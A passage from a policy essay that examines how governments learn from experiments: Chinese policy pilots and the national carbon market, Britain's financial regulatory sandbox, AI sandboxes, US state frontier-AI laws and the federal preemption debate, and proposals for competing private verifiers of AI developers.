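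The national market took much longer than planned. According to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*, the government moved the launch from 2015 to 2016, then 2017, and later 2021. Stian Reklev of the news service Carbon Pulse blamed the difficulty of collecting reliable emissions data, political infighting and a government reshuffle in 2018. Trading began in July 2021 and at first included only power generation. ICAP, an international partnership of governments interested in carbon markets, reports that the market now also includes steel, cement and aluminium, and covers about 60 per cent of emissions. Permits sold for an average of about 71 yuan ($10) a tonne in 2025. The total number of permits still adjusts to actual production, so the market doesn't put a fixed ceiling on emissions.

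*China's Carbon Market* (Heggelund, Stensdal and Duan, 2022) describes the decade before the launch as a time of preparation and testing. The pilots gave officials practice, but it is harder to say what they showed about the best design. The seven regions differed in wealth and industry as well as rules, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

It is also unclear how well the seven regions represented the country. Zhang says the government deliberately chose regions at varying stages of development, while Wang and Yang count all of them among the most developed places in China. Both descriptions are partly right, since Hubei was much poorer than Beijing but none of the poorest provinces took part. Local governments with fewer trained staff probably find it harder to check a factory's emissions, so a pilot without them may have understated the data problems that later delayed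 the national market.

### Where ministries put their pilots

To find out whether such choices of site were typical, Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 pilots initiated by 98 ministries and commissions. The pilots lasted a little over two years on average. About 46 per cent never became national policy, so they were more than a formality. But in 31 per cent of cases, the central government had published a detailed timetable for extending the policy before the pilot began.

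The National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many of the most important pilots, says that the sites "should be fairly representative". For each pilot, Wang and Yang compared GDP per person in the chosen places with that in comparable places left out, using figures from the year before the trial. The chosen places were richer in 80.7 per cent of the pilots, whereas random selection would have made them richer in about half. The gap was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in 50.5 per cent of the pilots, compared with about 10 per cent expected under random selection.

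The difficulty of the policies doesn't seem to explain the skew. Richer places tend to have more capable administrations, which might be the only ones able to try a complicated policy, and that would be a good reason to choose them. But the skew would then be greatest in the most complicated pilots, and it was slightly greater in pilots that involved a single ministry than in those that involved several. It was also worse for policies without a timetable for national adoption, even though the central government was less certain about these and so had more to learn from a fair test.

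Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the skew to officials' interests. A local leader who took part in a successful pilot was 22.3 per cent more likely to win promotion, but taking part in a failed one brought no such benefit. Cities joined more pilots when their leaders were young and junior enough to have good prospects of promotion. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the number of pilots that the ministry assigned to that province rose by 28.8 per cent. The central government seems to have avoided places with recent unrest, even though it would want to know if a policy failed only where people were already angry.

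### Extra effort, and results that did not last

Officials who need a pilot to succeed can spend more money on it. Wang and Yang measured this using county budgets in broad fields such as agriculture and infrastructure. When a county started a pilot, its spending in the pilot's field rose by about 5 per cent compared with its other spending and with spending in that field elsewhere. The rise was larger where the local leader had better prospects of promotion. When the same policies went national, the counties that then had to adopt them did not raise their spending.

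Ambitious leaders also wrote plans that differed more from those of earlier sites. They only wanted to stand out, which is a simpler motive than that of Callander and Harstad's districts.

None of this would matter much if the central government allowed for it when judging the results. Wang and Yang tested whether it did by looking at events that could make a county look successful but had nothing to do with the policy. Local governments earn money by converting farmland for building. Counties with flat land can sell more of it, and they gain most when interest rates favour developers. If such a windfall doubled a pilot county's land revenue, the policy on trial there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 points if a new leader arrived partway through the pilot with career incentives one standard deviation stronger than the previous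 leader's.

These effects are small compared with the overall adoption rate of about 54 per cent, but they are hard to explain if officials in Beijing were asking how each policy would have worked in an ordinary county with an ordinary leader.

A hypothetical example shows how the two biases add up. Suppose a policy raises yearly growth by 2 percentage points in rich counties and lowers it by 1 point in poor ones. If eight out of ten pilot counties are rich, the average gain in the pilot is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 points. Extra spending by local leaders adds another 0.5 points, so the ministry sees a gain of 1.9 points. The government then extends the policy, without the extra money, to a group of counties that is half rich and half poor. Their average gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points, which is 74 per cent less than the gain in the pilot.

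The figures in the example match Wang and Yang's estimate that a pilot policy's effect on local growth fell by 74 per cent once the policy spread beyond the pilot sites. Some decline would occur even with representative sites and normal effort, because every measured result includes some luck, and a government that extends the policies with the best results will extend some lucky ones. Growth is also a crude measure for policies with other aims, such as cleaner air. But counties that resembled the pilot sites did gain more than others from national adoption, as one would expect if the pilots had favoured policies that suit rich places.

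A reform of county finances would have looked much better if it had been tried only in the first counties chosen. From 2003, provinces began to deal directly with selected counties instead of going through the cities above them. The first counties were much richer than the rest, and they benefited. By 2007 the newly chosen counties were poorer than average, and growth in poor counties worsened under the reform. Wang and Yang calculate that extending it to the whole country would have produced winners and losers but no overall gain. The government ended the pilot in 2015, after it had reached more than 1,200 counties, and did not make the reform national.

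Wang and Yang did not compare China with a country that adopts national policies without trying them first, so their results don't show that China would be better off without pilots. Their data also leave out local trials that never won central approval. The promise of promotion counteracts the free-riding seen in federal systems, so Chinese officials may experiment too much.

### More central direction since 2013

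Local governments used to supply most of the ideas that ministries could test. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced the key terms in 3.7 million policy documents and found that about 80 per cent of new policy ideas between 2004 and 2020 first appeared in a local government's documents. About two-thirds of these spread to several other cities within three years, and the central government eventually took up nearly a quarter.

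Copying between cities depended partly on the officials involved. When the official who had created a policy left, other places became about 40 per cent less likely to adopt it, which suggests that it had spread partly because that official promoted it. Cities whose leaders had similar ages and careers, and so were rivals for the same posts, learned less from each other. Spontaneous adjustment depends on people being willing to copy a competitor, and these officials often had reason not to. A central government can overcome this reluctance by ordering everyone to adopt what works.

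Since 2013, under Xi Jinping's doctrine of "top-level design", the central government has given many more orders. Luo and colleagues found that local governments became twice as likely to repeat central instructions word for word. Devising new policies no longer improved officials' chances of promotion, but complying promptly did. Central industrial policies also suited local conditions 18 to 22 per cent less well than local ones did. Some provinces with little wind, for example, built wind farms because of central targets. Luo and colleagues put the lost output at 400 billion yuan and estimate that the costs of centralisation outweighed its benefits by more than four to one. That ratio depends on how they judge whether an industry suits a place, so their finding that the costs were larger is more reliable than the ratio itself.

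Pilots have continued in this period, and the Tokyo Foundation found that 52 per cent of national documents about Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy, mentioned them. But *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023) concludes from two city-level attempts to attract foreign investment that experimenting has changed from a choice into an obligation. Officials who must run pilots, and who may lose out by departing from the central government's design, have little reason to find out whether that design is wrong.

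### How the British sandbox works

In 2016, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets firms test new products under supervision. A start-up that wants to offer a new kind of insurance, for example, would normally need full authorisation before it could take any customers. Getting authorisation takes time and money, which the firm must spend before it knows whether anyone wants the product.

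A test goes through four stages:

1. **Application.** The firm must show that its product is new, would probably benefit consumers, is ready to test, and needs the sandbox. Until 2021 the FCA invited applications twice a year, and it has since accepted them at any time.
2. **Cohort.** Under the original system, the firms accepted in one round formed a cohort and tested their products over roughly the same months.
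3. **Limited test.** The firm and an FCA case officer agree on how many customers may take part, how long the test will last (often about six months), and how the firm will compensate anyone it harms. A new firm gets an authorisation restricted to the test. The FCA can waive some of its own rules, but it cannot waive an act of Parliament.
4. **Exit.** The firm reports its results to the FCA. It can then ask for wider authorisation, change the product, or close it down under a plan that protects existing customers.

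The limit on customers contains the harm from a failed product, and the compensation plan makes the firm pay for it. Several firms can try competing products on their own initiative, but only after the FCA judges their ideas promising. The FCA can therefore reject a good but unpopular idea before anyone learns what it would have achieved.

VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* notes that about 50 countries introduced their own sandboxes despite little evidence that sandboxes helped firms raise money. Governments were copying the policy before anyone had measured its results, which is a weaker way to learn than copying a success.

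### What the funding study measured

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) was the first such evaluation. It compared firms that entered the sandbox at different times, because the FCA picks promising firms, which would probably raise more money than other financial start-ups anyway. If one firm entered in 2016 and a similar one in 2018, the money the second raised in 2017 can be used to estimate what the first would have raised that year without the sandbox. A general boom in the industry should affect both firms.

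After entering the sandbox, firms raised 15 per cent more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 per cent. The second figure is a relative increase, so a firm with a 10 per cent chance of raising money in a given quarter would have a 15 per cent chance after entry. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

The design deals with lasting differences between firms better than with differences in timing. A company may apply just when its product is ready and it is about to look for investors, in which case some of the money would have arrived without the sandbox. Investors may also treat admission as the regulator's seal of approval and move their money away from equally good firms outside, so that sandbox firms gain without any increase in total innovation.

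It was sensible to measure funding, because helping new firms raise money is one of the main aims of a sandbox. Investors struggle to judge an unfamiliar product when they don't know how regulators will treat it, and admission to a sandbox reduces that uncertainty. But funding doesn't measure whether customers are safe. A lender that hides its charges may attract investors because it is profitable, and it will survive longer than an honest rival. Assessing safety would require following customers after the test and comparing their losses and complaints with those of similar people who used existing products.

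### AI sandboxes by late 2026

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one it shares with other states. The original deadline for this was 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year moved it to 2 August 2027. Developers who follow the agreed plan in good faith do not face fines under the Act during the test, but they remain liable for any damage to others. Spain started early, choosing twelve high-risk systems for a trial in 2025 and then publishing guides to complying with the Act that drew on the experience. The guides may help other developers, but they don't measure whether the supervised systems did less harm.

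In the United States, Utah set up an "AI learning laboratory" under a 2024 law. A state office can agree with a company to relax particular rules for up to a year, with one extension. In January 2026 the office announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone. This is a simple version of the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed, because the software's use expands only after some evidence has come in. But 250 reviews can easily miss rare errors. If one renewal in 250 were dangerously wrong, the doctors would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no such error (0.996²⁵⁰).

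Texas's sandbox law took effect in January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources can admit companies for up to 36 months, during which Texas does not punish them for breaking the rules it has waived. Companies must report every three months on performance, risks and user feedback, and the department reports to the legislature each year. These reports could become a useful record if they include failures. No independent study seems to have compared outcomes inside and outside any of these AI sandboxes.

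A cap on customers also suits some AI products much better than others. A state can stop a prescription tool after 250 cases, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and an AI agent under test may harm people who never agreed to take part.

### Designs that would give better evidence

A central authority that chooses the experiments can fund those that nobody would run alone, stop the dangerous ones, and spread the successful ones. But the authority and the people it supervises both tend to want good news, and they usually control the evidence. Some design changes would make this less of a problem.

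Drawing lots would be the most direct way to correct the choice of places. A Chinese ministry could group counties by income and draw several from each group, so that poor counties would take part in proportion to their numbers. Some of the officials chosen would be less enthusiastic and might run the policy badly. But they will have to run it eventually if it becomes national, and the ministry needs to know what difficulties they have. Lots work less well for a policy like a carbon market. With only seven sites, chance could still produce an unrepresentative selection, and seven separate markets cannot show how firms would trade nationwide.

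Random assignment would not stop the chosen officials from making a special effort. A ministry could fix a pilot's budget at the level it expects to afford nationally, and promote people for accurate reports as well as good results. Changing the basis for promotion is difficult, since hope of promotion is one reason officials take part. An easier check is to run a second wave of pilots under ordinary conditions. If the benefit shrinks sharply in the second wave, the ministry finds out before every county has adopted the policy.

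A financial or AI regulator with more suitable applicants than places could also choose among them by lot, or admit them all in random order. Researchers could then study how entry affects firms' funding without worrying that the best-prepared firms had entered first. They would learn less about consumer safety this way, because a start-up that loses the draw may have no customers to study. To study safety, the regulator could offer the new product to a random half of the people who volunteer to try it, and follow both halves for long enough to detect losses that develop slowly.

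Publishing failures matters as much as random assignment. A regulator or ministry could register each trial before it starts, state what would count as success, and set a date for publishing the result, whatever it is. Wang and Yang could count the Chinese failures only because a university's legal database had kept documents that were no longer in force. Public failures would scare off some investors, as firms will object, but admission to a sandbox already attracts investors, and they would learn more from it if they could also see how many earlier tests failed.

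## State AI laws in the United States and the fight over federal preemption

An American state can pass an AI law without federal approval, as Brandeis thought it should, whereas a Chinese county needs a ministry's backing for an official pilot and a firm in Britain's sandbox needs the regulator's approval. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Since 2025, the White House and several members of Congress have tried to stop such laws through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Supporters and opponents of preemption both point to the effects of the state laws, although the most ambitious of these laws never took effect and others have barely begun to apply.

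### Colorado's act of 2024

In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed SB 24-205, which Holland & Knight (2026) calls the first American law to place broad duties on both developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. These systems help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. An employer that used software to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to check regularly whether the software marked some groups down unfairly.

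The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators later delayed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to overturn it, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that a federal magistrate judge ordered the state on 27 April 2026 not to enforce the act. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

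Accounts of the courts' role differ. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits. This is consistent with the April order if the judge only suspended enforcement and did not decide whether the act was constitutional. Either way, the act had produced no results for Colorado's legislators to consider, and they were responding to a lawsuit, complaints from industry and the advice of a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn.

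The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Companies must instead keep records and tell people when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about them. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law applies from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's pending challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

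After two years, nobody knows whether yearly impact assessments would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many people in the technology industry expected companies to avoid doing business in Colorado because of the act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Either the industry or EPIC could be right. Coloradans whom the act would have protected from February 2026 must wait until 2027 for a weaker version, and any company that prepared its assessments early paid for work that the new law doesn't require.

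Other states did learn about the political risks of imposing a broad duty of care on AI companies. A state that did so could expect a lawsuit backed by the federal government, and repairing the law could take three legislative sessions, by the count in Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*.

### Three laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have a narrower target, the few companies that train the most capable models. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights.

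The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws in detail. They differ mainly in these respects:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
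| Regular independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filings about the company's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the transparency provisions of the three laws substantially identical. New York and Illinois mostly required the same documents as California and added further duties. No state tried a different basic approach, such as making developers buy insurance or making it easier for victims to sue. A fourth bill, Utah's HB 286, used the same 10²⁶ threshold and California's 15-day deadline. It also added a new duty to publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots.

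The Utah bill would have been a useful variation, but it failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent before the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed". The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

Illinois legislators could copy the text of California's law but had hardly any evidence of how it worked. When Bullock wrote his essay in mid-2026, California's law had been in force for about five months and Illinois's audits had yet to begin. New York's law takes effect only on 1 January 2027. In Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories, other states can see how an experiment turns out, but here they adopted California's approach while California was still starting to implement it.

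California's law requires developers to publish a framework but does not say how good it must be. xAI, which sued Colorado, complies with one that Bullock describes as "barebones", with only a cursory and general account of how it reduces risks. Its competitors typically publish much fuller ones. California has no realistic way to make xAI match them, so the requirement has the least effect on the kind of developer that most needs it.

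It is unclear whether later laws will solve this. New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules of its own, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies very rigorously. Illinois relies on auditors, but the developer chooses and pays them, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to set detailed standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. Nobody has yet carried out these audits, but the prediction follows from the incentives.

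The three laws will be hard to compare even once they all apply. A developer that operates in all three states must obey all three, so no group of frontier developers will be subject to California's law alone. If incidents fall, nobody will be able to tell whether the cause was the audits, the shorter deadline or something unrelated to the laws. Colorado's act would have been easier to study, because researchers could have compared employers in Denver with similar employers in Salt Lake City.

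### Federal attempts to override the states

The first federal attempt at preemption came in the 2025 budget bill, which would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI, while sparing laws that help the industry. Supporters offered to shorten the ban to five years, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

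In November, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365. The order could not repeal state laws, but it told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes direct White House pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

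On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States would have kept their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, as well as zoning laws and rules for their own use of AI. The White House also opposed giving any new federal body broad power to regulate AI, so Congress would have removed many state requirements without creating an agency to regulate in the states' place.

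The next proposal offered the states' defenders more in return. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal duties for frontier developers and, for three years, barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the three frontier laws.

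Some of the draft's transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53. In that limited sense California's experiment worked, because it gave Congress a text that people had already negotiated. If the Senate had kept the ten-year ban in 2025, California would have had little reason to pass SB 53 that autumn, and Obernolte and Trahan would have had to draft from scratch or from the companies' voluntary policies.

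Few people liked the June draft. The trade groups BSA and ITIC supported it, but Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the co-chairs of a Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock thought it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but opposed it as written. He would have accepted a one-to-one replacement of the states' frontier laws with stronger federal ones. But the draft's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption law, and he expected courts to read it as preempting more than those frontier laws.

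On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had replaced the act almost seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied to the commission that it has no authority to preempt state law.

### What H.R. 9925 would displace

Obernolte and Trahan divided their draft into smaller bills and put most of its safety rules into one of them, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the bill is called, contains the preemption clause in Section 9(b). It would forbid states to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subjects:

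- disclosure of how developers handle catastrophic risks, including the results of their tests
- audits and verification by outside parties
- reports of safety incidents to a government.

States could still enforce general laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and decide what AI their agencies buy. State attorneys general could also help enforce the rules that states could no longer write, by receiving reports from developers and suing under the federal act.

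The clause is much closer to Bullock's one-to-one trade than the June draft was. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. But the clause has no expiry date, whereas the June draft would have lapsed after three years.

Its wording would also be open to dispute, because Section 9 does not define "new". A company could argue that a duty is new if it goes beyond the federal act, while a state could argue that a duty its legislature imposed in 2025 is not new. The sponsors' summary supports the company's reading, but a court would start from the text.

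A more serious problem is that the ban on state incident-reporting requirements covers more developers than the federal duties do. The bill defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but it requires reports only from frontier developers. On that wording, a state could not make the developer of a smaller model report a failed safety measure, except to protect minors, and the developer would not have to report it to the federal government either.

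The gap could widen, because the bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with a tenth of today's computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to bring it under the federal rules. SB 1047's cost threshold had a similar weakness, which DeepSeek's cheap training run exposed within months. A state with its own rules could respond sooner, but Section 9(b) would stop it from asking for incident reports.

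*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by September the bill was waiting for a committee hearing and Obernolte hoped for a vote in December. The outlook changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary in which Section 9(b) becomes floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive. By 29 November she had not released the full text.

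Politico reported that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At a debate in Washington on 1 December, EPIC's director Alan Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time.

### What the patchwork costs

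The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue. Wagener assumed that without state laws businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and therefore pay more tax.

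A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on those assumptions. If the government collects about 17 cents of tax on each extra dollar of output, $561 billion in tax requires about $3.3 trillion of extra output. If state laws slow adoption by only a tenth as much as Wagener assumed, the extra tax falls to about $56 billion and the total saving falls from $600 billion to about $95 billion. Both of his main assumptions come from CCIA itself, and no independent estimate supports them.

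The $600 billion figure is also of very little use in judging H.R. 9925. Requiring OpenAI to report a security breach to California officials is unlikely to deter a dentist from buying scheduling software. If state laws do slow adoption, the cause is more likely to be rules for companies that use AI, such as Colorado's, which the bill would leave in place.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave better evidence at the December debate, as reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some state laws require online services to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently, so a company has to work out state by state whether its product is covered. He argued that these costs are heaviest for small businesses, some of which may withdraw a service from a state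 because they cannot afford a lawyer to determine whether the law covers it.

These costs are real and resemble those of the conflicting boiler codes. But H.R. 9925, the leading bill, would not remove them, because it expressly preserves state laws on age verification and privacy. Small businesses don't train frontier models, and the three frontier laws already share most of their definitions. The argument that state laws conflict is therefore strongest against laws the bill would leave in place.

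Frontier developers can mostly comply with all of the state laws at once. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours satisfies New York and Illinois, and also California except in an emergency, when it has 24 hours. It must also send similar reports to several offices and pay for an audit, which is tiresome but manageable for a company with billions in revenue. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, found no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing laws. That claim was easier to make in December 2025, before any of the frontier laws applied, but early experience in California doesn't contradict it.

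### The case for leaving states room

State legislators argue mainly that AI is developing too quickly for states to wait for Congress. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it to challenge other state measures in court. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December debate. Between July 2025 and December 2026, Congress considered at least four versions of preemption and passed no comprehensive AI law, while three states enacted frontier AI laws.

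The states' record so far is better evidence that they can pass AI laws quickly than that they can correct them quickly. Colorado took two years to replace an act it had never enforced. California has known since early 2026 that a company can satisfy SB 53 with a thin document, and Bullock saw no realistic way for the state to demand more under the current law.

The governors claim less authority for the states than the legislators do. On 22 November the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks and that states govern the use of AI in areas they already supervise. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes this as a bipartisan agreement. Fiefia wanted a similar division that left children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Both versions resemble Elinor Ostrom's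 nested institutions.

Bullock argues for a federal law because the Commerce Department has decades of experience writing complicated technical rules and more resources than any state agency. Federal officials also act on frontier AI when they have no suitable law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock thought the decision might have been justified but objected that the company had no due process. H.R. 9925 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model nationwide, which no state could do, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill provides for deadlines, hearings and court review.

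But even a capable department may be unwilling to act. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. The White House also dismissed them for months, until Anthropic announced in April 2026 a model that was alarmingly good at hacking. Senior officials then considered mandatory licensing. If federal law bars states from acting, the whole country has to wait for the federal government to change its mind.

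### Whether one state's rule binds the whole country

A frontier developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. It cannot run one set of safety tests for Californians and another for Texans, and people in Ohio can read the framework it publishes online for California. The strictest state law therefore largely becomes the national rule, unless the company is willing to leave that state. If Illinois's audits lead a developer to fix a weakness in its security, people in all fifty states benefit.

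People in other states also share the cost, although they did not vote for the legislators who imposed it. Brandeis assumed that the rest of the country bears no risk from a state's experiment. That is true of a Colorado law about employers in Colorado, since a company can change how it screens applicants in Denver without changing anything in Phoenix, but not of a law about how companies develop models. Preemption's supporters have a fair point here, even if the costs are small, because it is better for a national legislature to make national rules.

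One state's power over the others is still limited. A company can withdraw its product from a state, as Schruers warned, and a small state would have trouble preventing that. Few companies would give up the California market, but even California could not make xAI explain itself properly. So California set a national rule about which documents developers must produce, but left the quality of those documents to the developers.

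### Free-riding and harmonisation

Frontier AI laws give states a stronger incentive to free-ride than they have in Callander and Harstad's model. Once California requires developers to publish a framework, Nevada residents can read it even if Nevada has no such law. Other states get most of the benefit without even the small effort of copying the law, so it is not surprising that only three states have passed such laws and that the laws are so alike.

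Federal pressure makes free-riding worse. In the earlier example, a district with nobody to copy gained only 0.2 by experimenting (0.5 − 0.3). If the threat of a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money outweighs that gain, the district stops experimenting too, and nobody experiments. The Justice Department can deter states from going first even if it doesn't win its cases. Colorado, which went first, had to face both xAI and the federal government in court.

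In the model, the central government harmonises policy only after the experiments are over, but under the June draft and H.R. 9925, Congress would choose a rule when one state had less than a year of experience and the other two had none. It would be picking the earliest design rather than the one that worked best. The chance that its law would become the national rule may have encouraged California to write it carefully, but in the model that incentive is weak when there are fifty states.

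Harmonisation is easier to justify for rules about developing a model, where uniformity is valuable because the same model is used everywhere. But most of that uniformity already exists, since developers have to meet the strictest state law. Preemption would mainly change who decides how strict the national rule is. The case for leaving rules to the states is much stronger for uses of AI such as hiring or medicine, because uniformity is worth less there and differences between states could produce evidence about which rules work.

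Floor preemption would keep some of the states' experiments and guarantee a federal minimum even if California repealed its law. It would not give companies a single rule, because Illinois could still require more than Congress did. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law was stricter than the federal one. If the federal act set a 15-day deadline and a $1 million fine, and a state law set a 72-hour deadline and a $50,000 fine, a court could reasonably find either one stricter.

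A federal floor also limits what states can learn. They can test whether a stricter rule works better, but not whether a lighter one would work as well. If Congress had made Colorado's 2024 act the national minimum, Colorado could not have replaced it in 2026, even if its legislators thought it was badly written.

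## Competing private verifiers for AI developers

A state can test only the rules its legislature passes, and the three states with frontier AI laws passed much the same rules. Some writers would rather have private organisations experiment. The government would choose a result, such as models that do not help amateurs break into computer networks. It would then license several independent private verifiers, which would compete to check whether developers achieve that result. California enacted a law on such verifiers in September 2026, but it left out most of what the proposals asked for.

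### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two weaknesses in existing regulation. Legislators and officials lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as fair hiring into tests for an AI system. They therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies, which have the skill but do not answer to voters. For example, a 2021 international standards document offers statistical measures of bias, although what counts as discrimination is for legislatures and courts to decide.

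Their alternative works in five steps:

1. The government sets the outcome. This can be a number, such as the rate at which a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private bodies apply for licences and show that their methods can achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed verifier. Each company chooses its verifier, pays it, and can switch to another.
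4. The verifier writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. One that oversees banks might use its own AI tools to sample their transactions automatically.
5. The government audits the verifiers against the outcome. A verifier whose clients fall short can lose its licence.

A company gains no protection from lawsuits under this scheme. It hires a verifier because it may not operate without one.

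Competition is supposed to lower the cost of checking without lowering its quality. According to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, the government holds all verifiers to the same outcome, so they do not compete on how well they achieve public goals. But a verifier can also cut its price by checking less carefully, so the scheme depends on the government noticing this.

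Hadfield and Clark expect verifiers to work in many countries, with governments recognising each other's standards where they wish. They do not claim that the model suits every problem. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that verifiers would oversee, so he has a stake in the proposal.

### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows heavily from Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary for developers. A commission of officials and outside experts would license verifiers that are technically competent and independent of the industry. Each verifier would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that meet them, and audit those developers once a year. Ball does not specify who should pay, though he expects verifiers to compete on cost and thinks philanthropists would gladly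 help fund them.

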